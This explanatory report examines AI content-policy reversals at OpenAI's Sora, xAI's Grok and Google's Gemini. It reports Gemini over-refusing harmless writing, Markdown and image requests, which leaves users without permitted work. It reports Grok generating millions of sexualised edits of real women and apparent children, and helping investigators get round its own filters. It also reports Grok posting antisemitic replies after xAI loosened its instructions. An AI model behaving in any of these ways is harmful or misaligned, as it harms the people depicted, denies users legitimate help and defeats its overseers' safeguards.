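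Some of this is believable. When people flooded the internet with Studio Ghibli-style pictures in the spring, OpenAI kept most of its new image rules, including the opt-out for public figures, and suffered little for it, so it may have expected the same with video. But Ghibli was a poor precedent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) points out that copyright protects characters but not animation styles. Altman's surprise about video is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's launch-day safety post, which said the company had made its policies stricter than those for images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

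Critics accused OpenAI of asking for forgiveness rather than permission. Steven Stein, an entertainment-industry litigator, told TheWrap that companies racing for market share skip the legal checks they would normally do. The campaign group Public Citizen demanded in November that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, alleging that the company had rushed the release to get ahead of competitors. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a paper in the University of Miami's law review, objected that OpenAI was leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse that the company could have prevented.

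The critics' best evidence came from Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships. He told Renbarger and colleagues that the company had not wanted so many guardrails that they would stifle people's creativity, pointed out that competitors allowed the same kinds of videos, and said of Sora, "We don't want it to be at a competitive disadvantage." He said this while the opt-out was still OpenAI's policy, so he was not making excuses for reversing the policy. Few statements in these disputes link a permissive content rule so directly to competition. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* notes that Altman's reversal came a few hours after Shetty's remarks appeared. The timing may be a coincidence, since The Decoder reported that early users were already seeing blocks on terms such as "South Park".

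OpenAI's contact with Hollywood before the launch gives both sides some support. OpenAI did talk to studios and agencies, as Altman said, but it began alerting them only in the week before release, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's New Video Generator Would Require Copyright Owners to Opt Out* (2025), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report published the day before the launch. Newcomer described the contact as a terse notice with hardly any meetings. OpenAI was secretive because it feared leaks, and it had barely let its own staff try the app. Still, a week was only enough time to tell studios about a decision, not to learn much from their answers or for them to list every character they owned.

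The agencies also heard contradictory things. In Cho (2025), *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood*, an unnamed agency executive called OpenAI "purposely misleading". Some firms were told to expect an opt-in for both likenesses and characters, and others were told the opposite. Two people familiar with the talks told Lee and Masunaga that actors would be in Sora unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes this and says it always meant to give people control over their likeness. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* may reconcile these accounts. It reports that the agency WME first heard that its clients would have to opt out one by one, and later that OpenAI would not use their likenesses without permission. If that is right, OpenAI may have dropped an opt-out for actors under pressure before the public saw it. Deliberate deception remains an allegation, because the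 executive was anonymous and the agents had a stake in the dispute. The same confusion could have arisen if several OpenAI employees were explaining an unfinished policy.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had planned the outrage. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in *Furor over Sora “opt out” for copyright owners* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) that an uproar follows every big OpenAI launch, citing the earlier ones over the Ghibli pictures and a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that Sora's launch was "absolutely not a press stunt" and that he would have run a stunt differently. Lee's pattern is real, but it shows that OpenAI is willing to launch first and argue later, which is a weaker charge than staging a controversy. No internal document or named insider has shown that OpenAI intended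 to retreat once it had the attention.

The evidence supports the central part of the critics' case. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued other AI companies over their characters, and Cho's source described the first talks between one agency and OpenAI as contentious. OpenAI must have expected objections when it chose the opt-out, and Shetty gave competition as one reason for that choice. OpenAI could have learned only from the launch how angry owners would be and how many people would make videos of SpongeBob dressed as a Nazi.

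### The Disney licence and the end of Sora

Disney, which had ordered OpenAI to keep its characters out of Sora, later agreed to license them. The three-year deal would have let Sora users make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, and Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The agreement fits Altman's prediction that owners would agree to take part once they could set the terms. It also fits the view of legal experts who told Lee and Masunaga in October that Hollywood's protests might be meant to force OpenAI to buy licences.

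OpenAI's last change to Sora's likeness rules loosened them. On 23 March 2026, it announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had agreed. This let the uploader vouch for other people's consent, whereas people in cameos had given it themselves. OpenAI restricted these videos more than cameos, and restricted them further when a photograph included children.

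The change had almost no time to have an effect, because OpenAI announced Sora's closure that day or the next (accounts differ), and the app went offline on 26 April. The Disney agreement collapsed after the announcement, before any money had changed hands. OpenAI shelved its plans for an erotic mode in ChatGPT the same week.

The reported reasons for closing Sora were commercial. It used enormous computing resources for the revenue it brought in, and OpenAI wanted those resources for robotics and software agents. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put the losses at roughly $1 million a day. Users spent $367,000 in the app in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*, although most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Rivals had also overtaken it. Kling, a Chinese video app, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March to Sora's 4.7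 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Sacra's analysts added that Kling's owner, Google and TikTok's parent company could all learn from their own huge video platforms, while OpenAI had to obtain footage through deals. None of this shows that OpenAI closed Sora because of its content rules or the fight over them.

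## Grok's image tools and its July 2025 chatbot instructions

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, its rules required the consent of any living person who appeared in a video. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was far more permissive with its chatbot, Grok. In December 2025 it gave everyone on X, the social network it owned, a tool for editing other people's photographs. Within days, users had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and of people who appeared to be children. xAI tightened the rules twice in January 2026, but regulators and courts were still dealing with the episode at the end of the year.

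xAI had an earlier, smaller crisis in July 2025, when it told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and the chatbot began posting antisemitic material.

### Three image tools

xAI gave Grok an image generator on 13 August 2024, when it released its Grok-2 model. The pictures came from FLUX.1, a model made by the German company Black Forest Labs, and only paying X subscribers could request them. Subscribers soon posted realistic fakes of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden, twelve weeks before a US presidential election. They also made pictures of copyrighted characters such as Mickey Mouse. OpenAI was still trying to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figure. Grok did refuse requests for nudity, so xAI started out looser than its rivals on politics and copyright but not on sex.

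In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which made pictures and short videos. One video setting, called "spicy", could produce partial nudity. A reporter for The Verge used it on a picture of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without asking for nudity. The video broke xAI's acceptable use policy, which prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. Google and OpenAI did not offer nudity in their video tools.

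In a later lawsuit over Grok, Virginia said that most major developers had designed their products to prevent anyone from making sexualised pictures, so as to avoid pictures of people who had not consented, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Musk, by contrast, has described xAI's rule for the United States as allowing "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film can show. To enforce that rule, xAI's filters had to distinguish imaginary people from real ones and adults from children on every request.

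In December 2025, xAI built its editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account. A stranger could now take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate the result on the same site (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Users could also request an edit in a public reply to Grok's account, which then posted the picture publicly. "Nudifying" tools already existed elsewhere, but none had an audience this large. OpenAI's rules required a real person's explicit consent before anyone edited a picture of them.

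People had been using Grok to undress others in images for months before the December release. In June 2025, a post on X complaining about this had more than 27 million views, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The December release mainly let more people do it, and more easily.

### Two weeks in January

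In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half contained people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Requests then soared, and Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some of the women pictured were musicians, actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of the site. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" in reply to a sexualised picture of herself.

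Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X the same day. Musk first responded by laughing at the pictures, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, and he kept posting about Grok's rising usage as the criticism grew.

Conger and colleagues date the first restriction to 8 January, though many reports give 9 January. X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but paying users could still make the kind that had caused the outcry. Critics accused the company of charging for abuse, and Virginia's lawsuit later argued that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". A payment record may deter some users because it makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't protect women from users who pay anyway.

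Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.

On 14 January, X announced the second and more important set of restrictions. Nobody, including paying users, would be able to use Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X would also block users from creating such pictures "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and xAI would do the same in the separate Grok app. This kind of blocking, called geoblocking, depends on where the user is, so a woman whose country bans these pictures is not protected from users in countries that allow them.

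X imposed its first restriction eight days after Musk's bikini post, and its first restriction addressing the pictures themselves six days later. This was about seven months after the complaints of June 2025.

### What users could still do

Outside testers soon found gaps in the restrictions. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The account restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still use the app to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. This was consistent with the geoblock as xAI had described it, though headlines about a ban could have led readers to expect a broader restriction.

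Some later results are harder to reconcile with xAI's stated rules. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the Grok platform. Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November and called its protections inconsistent and ineffective. Grok helped them get round its filters, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated news digest summarising a WIRED report. The chatbot never asked whether a photograph showed a real person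 or whether that person had consented.

Virginia's test results are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. These reports show that testers could get forbidden pictures, but none measures how often the filters fail. The January restrictions clearly reduced the number of pictures posted publicly, and some Grok users complained that moderation had become too tight. But different testers, over about ten months, all found that Grok could still make sexualised edits of real people.

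### How many pictures there were

The estimate that newspapers quote most often, from the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted this to 190 pictures a minute, with one of a child every 41 seconds. Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for *The New York Times*. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh had already published an hourly count, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported.

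| Estimate | Period | Pictures examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of pictures |
| Oh | 24 hours in the week of 5 January | Pictures Grok's account posted on X | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Sexual pictures of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%) |
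| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexual positions, revealing clothing including swimwear, or fluid meant to look sexual | About 3 million of 4.6 million (65%) |

The three estimates of volume are similar once converted to daily rates, at roughly 160,000 pictures a day for Oh, 200,000 for Conger and colleagues and 270,000 for CCDH. CCDH's is the highest partly because it counted men and children as well as women. The methods differed, but the estimates are within a factor of two of each other, so the scale is not in serious doubt.

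The content of the pictures is less certain. CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualised pictures, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and with a sample that large, chance could change the estimated total by only about 1%. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. CCDH's rules include pictures of people in ordinary swimwear, so Musk's joke picture of himself would count. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the 3 million pictures may therefore show users who edited photographs of themselves, so the total should not be read as a count of victims. However, the total also excludes pictures people made privately in the Grok app.

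The figure for children rests on 101 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, particularly one that a machine has altered. AI Forensics found in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 2% of all the pictures it collected showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share of 0.5%. The 2% includes some adults and is not limited to sexualised pictures, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A Google Gemini model judged the ages.

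These details can be lost when others cite the figure. In an article on EU law, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) wrote that users had generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and its definition of "sexualised" is broader than most legal definitions of abuse material. Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict CCDH's finding, because an image of a child can be sexualised, and in some cases illegal, without nudity.

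Conger and colleagues compared Grok's sexualised pictures with the videos on Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 explicit videos of 3,800 people. Most of Grok's pictures were milder, but each day its account posted several times as many sexualised pictures as the forum had videos, on a site where the victims' friends and employers could see them.

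### What xAI's staff say happened

What xAI knew beforehand determines whether the flood was a failure of enforcement or a decision to launch with weak filters. Most of the public evidence comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to their detailed request for comment.

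The *Post*'s best evidence concerns xAI's move towards sexual content. In spring 2025 the company gave staff who trained Grok a waiver warning that they would have to work with sexual, violent and offensive material. The *Post* obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The reporters also obtained and verified code from Grok's website containing the instructions for its AI companions, which show xAI using sexual and emotional content to keep people talking. xAI had told Ani, an anime-style character, to be possessive of the user, expect undivided adoration and readily turn to sex. It had told another companion to leave users "breathless and wanting more".

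There is no such document for the image tools, and the account of them rests mainly on unnamed people:

- Three people said xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so as not to teach the chatbot to make it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025.
- One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.
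- Two people said safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities.
- Two people said xAI's own safety team, which dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the strength of this evidence. Vergnolle, for example, cites internal documents for the size of the safety team, but the *Post* cited two people. The state lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so they do not confirm these claims by repeating them.

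The reported warnings matter most because, if X's managers had read them before December, they released the editing tool knowing what people would do with it. The *Post* did not publish the messages, but a court could order the company to produce them. Even without the messages, the company almost certainly knew about the problem, since the post with 27 million views was on its own site.

The same reporting also describes disorganisation, with X's safety staff struggling to find out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. X's filters mostly detected child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, which does not automatically catch a picture newly altered by AI. Three senior staff responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, shortly before the tool reached everyone on X. A former employee, also unnamed, quoted in *What’s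 behind the mass exodus at xAI?* blamed the sexual content partly on the dismissal of safety staff and said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, which suggests it thought it had too few.

Musk said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may occasionally produce something unexpected, which xAI then fixes. Such hacking may account for some of the worst pictures, but users got the great majority by asking for them in a few plain words.

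Virginia's complaint quotes instructions published by xAI that told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. They also stated that words such as "girl" do not necessarily refer to a minor. That is true, and a chatbot that treated every "girl" as a child would refuse many harmless requests. But because Grok's tools could also edit strangers' photographs, the instruction favoured the user where a mistake would do the most harm.

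### Whether it brought in users

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had championed a new measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to Grok. Virginia alleges that sexual content was a strategy for winning customers. Its complaint, quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), says Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits". Vergnolle cites a March 2026 *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspected Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. Nobody has proved either claim in court.

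Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The app rose into the top ten on Apple's chart of free apps, from dozens of places below ChatGPT, and Musk boasted that it was reaching first place in one country after another. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that engagement on the site was the highest in its history.

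The growth has other plausible causes besides the pictures. Bier did not mention them, and he was describing four days in which the United States captured Venezuela's president, when any news site would have been busy. Sensor Tower's period also includes several days after the restrictions of 14 January, and heavy, mostly hostile press coverage of Grok. The figures show that the scandal did not drive users away, but it is unknown how many came for the editing tool or how many stayed. Musk publicly celebrated the growth while the pictures were spreading. That matters more to the allegation about motive than the figures do, although it shows what he valued in January rather than why xAI released the tool in December.

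### Investigations, blocks and lawsuits

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX therefore now faces most of the legal consequences.

| Where | What happened | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporary blocks on Grok from 10 and 11 January | Both lifted by early February |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation of X from 12 January | Open, with no findings |
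| European Union | Commission investigation of X from late January | Undecided |
| France | Search of X's Paris offices on 3 February, judicial investigation announced on 7 May | Prosecutors want Musk placed under formal investigation |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection lawsuits filed on 23 November | Unresolved |

As of the latest published update in each of these cases, none had led to a fine over Grok's images. Indonesia and Malaysia were the quickest governments to respond, and they could block Grok without first finding that anyone had broken the law.

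Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a site's advertisers and payments or have internet providers block it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, the regulator has narrowed its case and will now concentrate on whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, but X fixed this, and the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

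Ofcom's investigation also covers only X. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom is therefore examining the site where xAI imposed its strictest rules, while much of what testers later found came from the separate app. Britain's data protection regulator opened a parallel investigation.

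In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although it was built into the site. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok whether it is part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep its riskiest feature out of the reports by treating it as a separate product. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act.

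The French case is criminal and began with other allegations. *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (Reuters, 2026) describes it as concerning abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him on 20 April. They then asked investigating judges to place him, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage that comes before any decision on a trial. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) describes a book in which the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling in late August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

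According to Branch's *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026), the US federal government largely did not intervene. Most of the pressure therefore came from the states. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. The same month, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding further action (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI*, 2026).

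Virginia and Oregon then sued in November. Both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Virginia says this includes X's statements about the January restrictions. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was in itself an unlawful trade practice. That claim could matter more to other AI companies, because it does not depend on what a company promised. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and the total could be very large if the court counts each picture or each user as a separate violation. The states also allege that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children were incomplete, which left the centre unable to act in 90% of cases.

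The company answered the lawsuits with a long statement on X about protecting children, in a far more serious tone than Musk's in January. It has also tried to hold users responsible, and in July it sued a 67-year-old man, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026). He may well be liable, but that would not settle whether the company should have released a tool that could do this. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued the company over sexual material that abusers made from photographs, including one plaintiff's yearbook and homecoming pictures.

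### The "politically incorrect" instruction

xAI's other reversal concerned text, and it is easier to follow because the company had begun to publish Grok's system prompts. It started doing so in May 2025, after Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change.

In June, Musk complained that Grok repeated the views of established news organisations. He asked users to send him "divisive facts" for its training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Two days later, the published prompt contained new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.

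On 8 July, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames tended to spread hatred of white people. xAI began deleting the posts that day, removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. It also said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being too eager to please its users and too easy to manipulate. xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July.

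The company apologised on 12 July and gave a more technical explanation. It blamed a change to code that fed instructions to Grok's account on X, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The company said an update on the night of 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Under these, Grok was to be candid even if that offended politically correct people, match the tone of the post it was answering, and keep its replies engaging. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed those views in its replies.

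Much of this explanation is plausible. An instruction to match a user's tone is dangerous on a site where some users are extremists, and the worst posts did fall within those 16 hours. But outsiders could not inspect the code at the time. The explanation also omits xAI's change to the published prompt a day earlier, which it then partly reversed. Grok had already written about the supposed influence of Jewish executives in Hollywood on 6 July, before the faulty update. The old instructions probably made the effects of a deliberate change in tone much worse, without being the whole cause.

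xAI had therefore loosened Grok's instructions on purpose, but there is no sign that it wanted antisemitic posts, which were no help to a company about to launch its most important model. The available evidence points to Musk's dislike of what he called "woke" answers as the motive, more than to a plan for attracting users, although the instruction to keep replies engaging suggests the two were hard to separate.

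xAI's removal of the "politically incorrect" line was also incomplete, because the same wording was in Grok 4's prompt at launch. xAI dropped it around 15 July, after users noticed that the new model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering.

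## Google Gemini's pause on images of people and its stricter filters of 2026

Grok got xAI into trouble by allowing too much, while Google's chatbot, Gemini, has twice drawn complaints for the opposite reason. In February 2024, three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people because a safeguard meant to show a variety of people had produced Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. In August 2026, users reported that Google had tightened the Gemini app's filters so much that it refused harmless creative writing. Neither episode followed a known loosening, so both help test the idea that companies tighten their rules only after relaxing them. There is good evidence for the 2024 episode but little for the 2026 one.

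### What went wrong in February 2024

Google added an image generator to Gemini, then called Bard, at the start of February 2024. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Google's search and advertising businesses, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the generator to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people.

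Google had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people. When a user asks for a person walking a dog without naming an ethnicity, a model that copies the most common pictures in its training data may draw the same sort of person every time. Google wanted variety in these cases. When a user did name an ethnicity, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog", Gemini was supposed to draw exactly that.

The tuning failed on prompts that leave out ethnicity because the historical context implies it. Users who ask for a Viking, for example, expect him to look Scandinavian without having to say so. Gemini varied people's ethnicity in these pictures too, which led to the Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers that Gizmodo (2024) described.

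Raghavan also admitted that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some "very anodyne prompts" that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Users noticed in particular that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google said its rules allowed the white veterinarian, so refusing to draw her was an over-refusal.

Together, the two faults looked like a policy of leaving white people out. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, which is believable because the faults he described would produce that pattern without anyone intending it. But he wrote that the model became too cautious "over time", and a finished model doesn't become more cautious by itself. Someone at Google presumably kept adjusting the model, its instructions or its filters, and Raghavan did not say who changed what, or whether this happened before or after launch.

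### The pause and the return

The pictures went viral in the third week of February, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* dates this to 22 February. Raghavan apologised the next day and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

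In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and offensive responses "completely unacceptable". He promised changes including better launch processes, more robust evaluations and more red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail before release (Michigan Public, 2024). These promises suggest that Google thought it had tested too little. A few dozen requests for historical scenes would probably have exposed the problem. The Gemini case may therefore resemble those of Sora and Grok, because a company in a hurry can fail to test new safeguards properly, not only new permissions.

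On 28 August 2024, just over six months after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would start generating images of people again over the following days, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers and business customers, in English only. Google still banned photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of children, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It did not adopt the far looser rules on politicians that Grok's first image generator had launched with two weeks earlier.

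The content policy hardly changed during the episode, since Gemini was not supposed to draw real people before or after the pause. Google instead removed Gemini's ability to draw people at all, which was much more than the part that had failed. For six months, users couldn't get a picture of even ordinary football players. A company that has loosened a rule can usually restore the old one, as OpenAI did in part with copyrighted characters in Sora, but Google had no earlier rule to restore. Removing the tuning would have corrected the images of Vikings but brought back the sameness it was meant to prevent, and it might not have stopped the refusals.

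Google paused Gemini's images of people for all users within days of the outcry. xAI later took longer to restrict Grok's images and at first exempted paying users, although Grok's pictures did far more harm. This may be partly because Gemini's failures embarrassed Google itself, while most of the people humiliated by Grok's pictures had no connection to xAI.

### What users reported in August 2026

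The fullest account of the 2026 tightening is The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), published on 8 September by a site devoted to documenting AI's failings. It blames a version of the Gemini app that came out around 26 August, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users complained that:

- Gemini stopped in the middle of role-play and collaborative fiction.
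- It blocked scenes that mentioned blood or injury, and sometimes suggested a crisis helpline.
- It refused a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a possible "security risk".
- Some blocks deleted the whole conversation.

One user also posted the results of 26 tests, which supposedly showed the filters blocking harmless character descriptions while allowing explicit anime-style pictures. This is plausible, and Sora's hastily extended filters made both kinds of mistake in October 2025. But the tests are one person's work, and The AI Downside dates them to both 9 August and 9 September, the latter a day after the article appeared.

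The Markdown refusal may have come from a security filter rather than a content policy. The user said Gemini had flagged the question as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for a model inside ordinary text. Filters against such attacks protect the system from hijacking and do not restrict blood in stories.

Better-established outlets have reported over-blocking in Google's products, though not this change. On 7 August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that the photo app, whose search uses Gemini, returned nothing for "cannabis" even where the drug is legal. In May 2025, Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* described a Gemini update that seemed to override developers' filter settings and broke apps for survivors of sexual violence. These reports make it plausible that the Gemini app also refused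 harmless requests.

It is much less certain when the filters became stricter. On 6 August, Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (2026) reported complaints that Google had sharply tightened its safety systems. A software vendor's blog post, Workalizer's *Gemini's Overzealous Safety Filter*, was online by 24 August. It quoted a post in which a user blamed an update a week earlier for making Gemini flag "EVERYTHING", including its own code. Another user said Gemini had filtered its own answer to whether cats or dogs were better. On Google's developer forum, users had been posting similar complaints about AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, since at least March in the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* The problem may have got worse in late August, but the complaints had started well before then.

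The version number also doesn't show which layer Google changed. Google (2026) describes safety filters and conditional system instructions as safeguards outside the model. Google can probably change these on its servers without anyone updating a phone. It also launched a new model that month, Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (Google, 2026), and a new model can refuse different requests under the same rules. The release notes fit a change of model at least as well as a change of filter. Sending the same prompts to the app before and after the update would have helped tell these apart, but the complaints mostly describe single conversations.

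Some writers on the developer forum praised Gemini 2.5 for its freedom, thought 3.0 was better still, and saw the later filters as a betrayal. If they are right, Gemini went through a slow cycle of loosening and tightening. However, the update that broke the survivors' apps in 2025 was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same generation the writers recalled as free. Different users may have had different filters, or the writers may have been working on topics the filters didn't block.

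### Google's silence

Google apparently neither announced nor explained stricter filters in the Gemini app, and it had not replied to Israel Hayom by the time the newspaper published its article. According to Workalizer's *Gemini's Content Filters*, a "Product Expert" on the support forum, apparently a volunteer, conceded that the filters sometimes "get it wrong", but that is not a statement from the company.

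The closest thing to an official explanation is a secondhand quote about AI Studio. A user quoted Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee who works on the product, as saying that the safety settings shown to users were a very old set, kept as a fallback for early Gemini models and no longer applicable in most cases. That would explain why some people were still blocked after choosing the most permissive setting. It would also mean that the settings developers could see had little effect and that the safeguards that mattered were elsewhere.

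Google has responded to other complaints about Gemini. In May 2026 it changed how it measured usage in the Gemini app, and users said they were reaching their limits too fast. It adjusted the limits about a week later, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). In July Josh Woodward, who runs the app, asked on X what Google should have fixed long ago and got more than 1,700 replies. The most common complaint was unreliable connections to Gmail, Docs and Google's other work tools. The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) does not mention filters among the complaints he answered. Perhaps few people raised them that month, or Google was less willing to discuss them.

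### The fall from 4.66 to 3.86

The AI Downside reports that the app's Google Play rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after the August update, citing figures from MWM, an app-tracking company. But other figures suggest that the two ratings measure different things.

| Source | Store and date | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Downside, citing MWM | Google Play, before and after about 26 August 2026 | 4.66, then 3.86 |
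| MWM | Apple's App Store, before and after 3 June 2026 | 3.66, then 2.87 |
| *Google Gemini App Audit* | Overall rating, early April 2026 | 4.65 from 33.7 million ratings |
| AppFollow | US App Store, 23 September 2026 or later | 4.7 from 2.27 million ratings |

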